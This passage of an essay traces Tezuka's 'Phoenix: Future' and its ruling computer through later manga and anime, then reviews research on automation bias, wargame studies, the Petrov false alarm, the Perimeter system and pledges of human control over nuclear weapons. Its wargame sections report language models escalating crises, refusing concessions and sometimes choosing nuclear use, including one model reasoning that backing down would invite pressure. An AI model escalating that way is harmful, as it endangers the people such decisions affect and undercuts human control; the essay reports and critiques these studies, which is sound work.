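The obvious comparisons in manga came about a decade after *Future*, so the story was early, but not necessarily first. A huge amount of manga appeared in magazines and rental books in the 1950s and 1960s, and much of it has never been reprinted, let alone translated. Someone would have to search it for earlier examples before calling Hallelujah the first computer to rule a city in a comic.

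The strongest claim for *Future* is only that none of the earlier stories compared here has computers that rule rival states and destroy mankind by fighting each other. Dick's computers fight but belong to the same state, Jones's serve rival states but unite, and Ellison's merge into one. Many less famous stories were not compared, and some might contain the same plot.

### Later Japanese computers

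Keiko Takemiya's manga *Toward the Terra* (1977–80) is set after people have ruined the Earth and handed control of society to computers. Children grow up with foster parents chosen by the system. At fourteen they take a test that erases their childhood memories and identifies anyone with psychic powers. People with these powers are called the Mu, and the computers try to kill them.

Like the Moopies, the Mu can reach directly into other people's minds and are marked for death by a ruling computer. Keith Anyan, the cold young man whom the computers have bred to lead mankind, arguably resembles Rock. But Keith turns against the computer that made him, which goes much further than Rock's anger after the break-up. Takemiya also makes the conflict one between two kinds of people, with the computers on one side and no counterpart to Lengud.

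Takemiya very likely read *Future*. She sent work to *COM* as a teenager in 1967, and *Toward the Terra* ran in *Manga Shōnen* while that magazine was publishing *Phoenix*. This doesn't show that the Mu come from the Moopies, though, and the computers that breed and sort children have a different source. They are closer to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) than to Yamato, where the reviewers describe no such system.

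Katsuhiro Otomo's *Fireball*, a fifty-page story from January 1979, is the one documented connection. In it, a supercomputer secretly runs a city while a ruthless woman director appears to be in charge. Rebels try to expose this. One rebel's brother, who works for the riot police, has slight psychic powers, so the director has his brain wired to the computer and much of his body cut away. When guards shoot the rebel, his brother wakes and turns into a ball of fire.

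Otomo named his tyrannical computer ATOM in homage to Tezuka's kind robot Astro Boy, who is called Atom in Japanese. His stated debt is to that series rather than to *Future*, though readers of *Future* may be reminded of Hallelujah. ATOM also has to hide, because people might overthrow it if they knew about it. That makes it much weaker than Hallelujah, which people believe can't be wrong.

Tezuka returned to the theme in the animated film *Phoenix 2772* (1980), which he co-wrote. It reuses Rock, Saruta, the firebird, a disobedient young officer and a forbidden love. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film, computers raise the children who don't belong to the ruling class and choose their roles in life. But a human elite is in charge and forbids dissent.

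The hero, Godo, refuses an order to kill harmless aliens, as Masato does. But when he falls in love with a daughter of the elite, the rulers send him to a labour camp, and no computer is involved. Rock, who enforced a machine's orders in *Future*, is now an ambitious politician with plans of his own. Some summaries say that the computers choose even the politicians, which would give them more power than the encyclopedia's account does, but they still don't give the orders.

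The government, short of energy, taps the magma under the Earth's crust and sets off earthquakes that ruin the planet. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that the politician responsible believes he is acting for the best. So when Tezuka told a similar story again, he kept the disobedience, the dying Earth and the rebirth, but had human beings rather than computers make the fatal mistake. The ruling computers were apparently the easiest part of *Future* for him to drop. They had also become ordinary by 1980, and the encyclopedia treats the world of the later story as a cliché.

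The film's most lovable character is again a machine, Olga, the robot who brought Godo up and loves him. The Phoenix eventually turns her into a human woman.

### Does the television version keep the computers?

The 2004 television series of *Phoenix*, directed by Ryōsuke Takahashi, adapts *Future* in its last two episodes and keeps the war. Prime Video's episode summaries describe a full-scale war between underground cities that exterminates the human race, and then a world devastated by nuclear weapons.

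It's uncertain whether computers start this war. The summaries don't mention any, and Carl Kimlinger, reviewing the third DVD, *Phoenix*, says only that things "go sour" in the cities. But summaries can leave computers out. The official Tezuka page on the manga, *Phoenix*, describes the plot without mentioning one, although the manga certainly has one.

Other details suggest that the series at least reduced Hallelujah's part. It tells the whole story in less than an hour, and the summary of the first episode starts after the lovers escape from Yamato. That leaves little time for the mayor, the break-up or the order to kill the Moopies. A published list of voice actors includes Masato, Tamami, Rock and the robot Robita, but not Hallelujah. Kimlinger also describes Rock as Masato's friend, whereas in the manga Rock is the superior who hunts Masato. If the series turned the computer's chief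 enforcer into a friend, it probably gave the computer a smaller role.

Kimlinger complains that the ending is rushed and lacks the sense of time it needs. He is objecting to the treatment of Masato's long wait, which he apparently saw as the point of the story. Anyone who knows *Future* only from television may remember an immortal man and a nuclear war without knowing that a machine was in charge.

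### Resemblance and influence

A shared plot is weaker evidence of influence than an artist's own statement or a borrowed detail too odd to be a coincidence, because many plots have several possible sources. Both of these stronger kinds of evidence link Otomo's ATOM to *Astro Boy*. There is neither for *Future*'s influence on the later governing computers in Japanese manga.

Badman wrote his review the morning after the last episode of the American television series *Battlestar Galactica* in 2009, and saw "some very clear similarities". In that series, robots destroy their human makers' worlds with nuclear weapons, and the survivors end up on a prehistoric Earth, where the cycle may begin again. The dates would allow for influence, because *Future* came out in English in 2002 and the new series began in 2003, but stories about the world ending and starting again are much older than either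 work. Badman doesn't claim any influence, and says the two differ completely in storytelling and emphasis.

Artists do acknowledge *Phoenix* as a whole. Naoki Urasawa, who later retold an *Astro Boy* story in his manga *Pluto*, has described the shock of reading the series as a schoolboy. The publisher VIZ claims in its advertisement for *Future* that the book's layouts and page designs "revolutionized Japanese comics". This is a sales pitch, but it's at least plausible, since Tezuka had to draw millions of years passing. The claim is only about page design, though, and an artist could learn a lot from how Tezuka arranges panels without caring that Hallelujah governs Yamato.

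The chapter ought to be useful in Japanese debates about AI because it contradicts the popular idea that manga has taught the Japanese not to fear robots. At an Asian Development Bank meeting in May 2016, someone asked the finance minister, Tarō Asō, whether investment in robots would put people out of work. He answered that the Japanese did not fear robots using human beings, and credited manga, in which Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon help people in trouble.

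Yasutaka Ueda and Masumi Kimura quote this remark and largely agree with it in *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会* (roughly, "A Society Where AI and Humans Coexist"). Their paper, submitted that November, contrasts friendly Japanese robots with the robot servants and villains of American comics. They trace the difference to religion, arguing that people who find spirits in stones and animals can easily accept a robot with a heart.

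*Future* is an awkward case for this theory, because the creator of Astro Boy also drew a computer that orders people about and then helps wipe them out. Ueda and Kimura discuss *Phoenix*, but they choose *Resurrection*, which has sympathetic robots. They add that the Japanese aren't used to the idea of something absolutely right. If so, a computer that is never wrong would be a foreign kind of god, and Tezuka gave it a foreign religious name. *Future* might fit that form of the theory, but it would not fit Asō's cheerful version.

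Ueda and Kimura also discuss the giant God Warrior in Hayao Miyazaki's manga *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind* (1982–94), an arbiter that they call a "decision-making AI" for situations that people can no longer handle. Such a machine might have helped Yamato, since the five cities had no arbiter. But God Warriors had already burned down the old civilization in Miyazaki's story, so an arbiter with enough power to enforce its verdicts may be as dangerous as the quarrel it is meant to settle.

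One paper can't represent all Japanese writing on AI, and others may well use *Future*. But Ueda and Kimura give a reason why researchers would be less likely to use it than *Astro Boy*. They cite the engineer Masahiko Inami, who says that researchers use science fiction as a common language, and that *Star Wars* or Doraemon's gadgets help them understand each other quickly. This works only with stories everybody knows. Astro Boy and Doraemon were on television for years, while Hallelujah first appeared in a magazine for experimental comics.

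Researchers on AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, could have learned even more from the chapter, because its computers are dangerous mainly to each other's cities. None of the critics and reviewers mentions any such use, though they would be unlikely to know of it. Most English-speaking researchers couldn't read the book until thirty-four years after Tezuka finished it. By then, Asimov's laws of robotics had long been the standard example, and anyone who wanted a story about two computers with nuclear weapons already had *Colossus*.

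## Does present evidence bear out the story's fear?

Present evidence supports the story's fear only in part. *Future* makes three claims we can check: people defer to machines they believe reliable, machines in charge of a dispute can escalate it, and states might let machines decide on nuclear use. In experiments, people sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice, though military cadets do so less than other young people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, often escalate in simulated crises, but how far they go depends heavily on the rules of the simulation. No government has announced that a machine may order a nuclear attack, and most nuclear states have promised to keep that decision with people.

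### Deference to a reliable machine

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting that advice when it is right, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

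Kahn and colleagues tested for both errors in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

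In the five easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 9 percent. These figures look low partly because the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

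They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. If the advice was correct in only half the rounds, people would have had to reject correct advice about nine times out of ten. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so the figure seems to include people who were already right.

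The result most relevant to Yamato is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 against 4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if it deserves its reputation. But Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. People seem to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, so they would probably be even less likely to check one they believe is infallible.

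The experiment is weak evidence about obedience, because participants were given a second opinion they could ignore without penalty, whereas Rock obeys an order he hates. The groups are also hard to compare. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in the practice rounds the public got 52 percent right, barely better than guessing, against the cadets' 77 percent. The researchers adjusted for this, but they admit they can't prove that West Point's training made the difference.

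### Two machines in a nuclear crisis

In an early wargame study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that most of these models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

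The closest match to the quarrel between Hallelujah and Lengud's computer is a tournament that Payne (2026), of King's College London, describes in *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

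Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

Payne reports the use of tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. This figure may be too high, because he counts every game that passed a certain rung on the escalation ladder, and some of the rungs above it are only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, which the accident rule then raised to all-out war.

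No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. In one game, Claude, playing against itself, reasoned that if it backed down, every rival in the world would see that pressure worked. Hallelujah has a similar reason not to give up the fugitives, though the risk is to its authority at home.

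Putting a machine on each side doesn't guarantee a war. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted forty turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory. When Claude played itself, the game went nuclear on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh.

Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a time limit and won six of its eight games with one, mostly by escalating much further. But that is only twelve games, and Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one.

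The rules encouraged aggression. Every game ended with a winner, so the players had little reason to look for a compromise, and some prompts told a player that its opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

### Does the nuclear taboo depend on language?

Payne concluded that the taboo against using nuclear weapons did nothing to stop the models. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that for some models, whether the taboo restrains them depends on the language they reason in.

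He had nine models advise a country called Alpha on a single move. Alpha's nuclear weapons are ready to fire, its rival has none, and launching wins the game at no risk. In one version, Alpha is already far ahead and will win without launching. In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs, while Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of the English runs and 13 percent of the Japanese runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

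Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to use Japanese. He suggests that Japanese carries associations with the atomic bombings, through its vocabulary and works such as *Barefoot Gen* and *Godzilla*. He hasn't shown that this explains the difference, and the Japanese name of Hiroshima appears just once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning.

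His test was also odd. The prompt deliberately left out civilians and moral considerations and presented the decision as a move in a game, because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

### One model, three different answers

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, asked models for advice in a more conventional way. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the use or threat of conventional force, or the use or threat of nuclear force. Eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

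The models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of the escalation answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. They chose one or the other 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences between the states' nuclear policies rather than bias.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in at least 93 percent of Touchent's runs, passed Payne's threshold for tactical use in 64 percent of its games, and chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Touchent offered it a victory without penalty, Payne gave it an opponent to beat, and Jensen and colleagues asked it for a policy recommendation. I would therefore distrust any headline about how often "AI" uses nuclear weapons unless it also gives the rules of the test.

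The models also gave different answers to the same question. In the escalation scenarios, all five runs of a question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Greater consistency did not always mean more caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

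A simulation can't show how a real government would behave. Real leaders have allies to consult, generals who may object, and families who would die in the war. They can also ask for more information, which Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format didn't allow. None of the three studies put the same questions to people, so they don't show whether a president's advisers would do better. A separate 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive, but it offered no nuclear options.

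### The false alarm of 1983

In the best-known real case, a person rejected a machine's warning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre outside Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm.

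He judged the alarm false because he thought a real surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, the ground radars showed nothing, and he didn't fully trust the new system. He later admitted that he hadn't been sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missiles.

Petrov was right to be suspicious even of a good machine. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, while a real attack comes on one night in 100,000. Over 100,000 nights it will give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If a second, independent system is equally good, both will give false alarms on the same night only about 0.1 times in that period. When both give an alarm, the chance of a real attack is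 therefore 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91 percent. The lack of any radar alarm was thus very strong evidence that there was no attack.

Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so the popular story that he single-handedly saved the world goes too far. But his superiors would have had only minutes to question it, in a month when Soviet fighters had already shot down a South Korean airliner. An officer who believed the satellites couldn't be wrong would have told them that missiles were on the way.

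### Perimeter

The Soviet Union soon had a system that came closer to Hallelujah. Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand" in the West, entered service in 1985. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders.

Former Soviet officers described the Perimeter system after the Cold War. Leaders first had to switch it on in a crisis. It then used sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether the links to the high command still worked. If it found explosions and the links were dead, the authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

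By most accounts, the Soviet Union considered a version of Perimeter without the crew and rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed and was on duty. Its present design is secret, so outsiders can't verify that a crew still has to act.

Unlike Hallelujah, Perimeter as the officers described it leaves the decision to people. But the crew in the bunker would have nobody to ask and little to go on except the machine's readings. If the sensors were wrong and the links had failed for some ordinary reason, the crew would have less chance than Petrov had of finding out.

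A serious argument for such a system is that a leader who knows retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is false. Without that assurance, he may feel he has to launch before he loses the chance. Payne also cites survey experiments suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. So a state could have a motive to give a machine more authority without believing the machine is wise.

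### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that did not define control or provide a way to verify it.

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear states as having said similar things: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. The American promise of 2022 went further than most because it covered every action critical to "informing" or carrying out the president's decision. Congress included a similar principle in the defence act for 2025, which says that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

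The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* quotes the resolution's main demand, that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command nuclear weapons until those weapons are gone.

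The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had already approved the draft on 6 November by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The two votes are easy to confuse, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists the later figures under the committee's draft.

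The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six have nuclear weapons, and four of those had already promised human control, so they probably objected to other parts of the text. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, a position nuclear states rarely like to endorse.

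The resolution also asks for more than the Lima statement did, because it calls for oversight of the whole command system and not just the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could satisfy the Lima statement by leaving that decision to its president, and still let software sort the warnings and draft the options with hardly any supervision.

General Assembly resolutions like this one are not binding. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls the text a cautious step, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. A broader resolution on military AI passed the same day by 167 to 5, but the United States and Russia voted against that one too.

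There was little progress in 2026. The review conference for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews (2026) reports that in September the United States told the Security Council it opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. The same report covers another AI resolution, a Russian draft that an Assembly committee approved that autumn by 79 votes to 57. The draft expressly excludes military uses.

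### Bad advice and too little time

Armed forces now use AI mainly to warn, analyse and advise. The American Maven Smart System, for example, helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in one Army corps, using Maven, matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

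This is far from Hallelujah's rule, since Maven's users can reject its suggestions and no government claims that its software is infallible. The more immediate danger is that a person with formal authority acts on bad advice because there is no time to check it. Keeping a human in charge doesn't help much if he only has time to agree. A president with ten minutes may read a recommendation once, without knowing that the same program would have recommended something else on a second run.

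More time would help, and so would a source of information that doesn't depend on the machine, such as the radars Petrov had. If a single program interpreted both the satellite and radar data, one fault could make them agree, and an officer in his position would take the agreement as confirmation.
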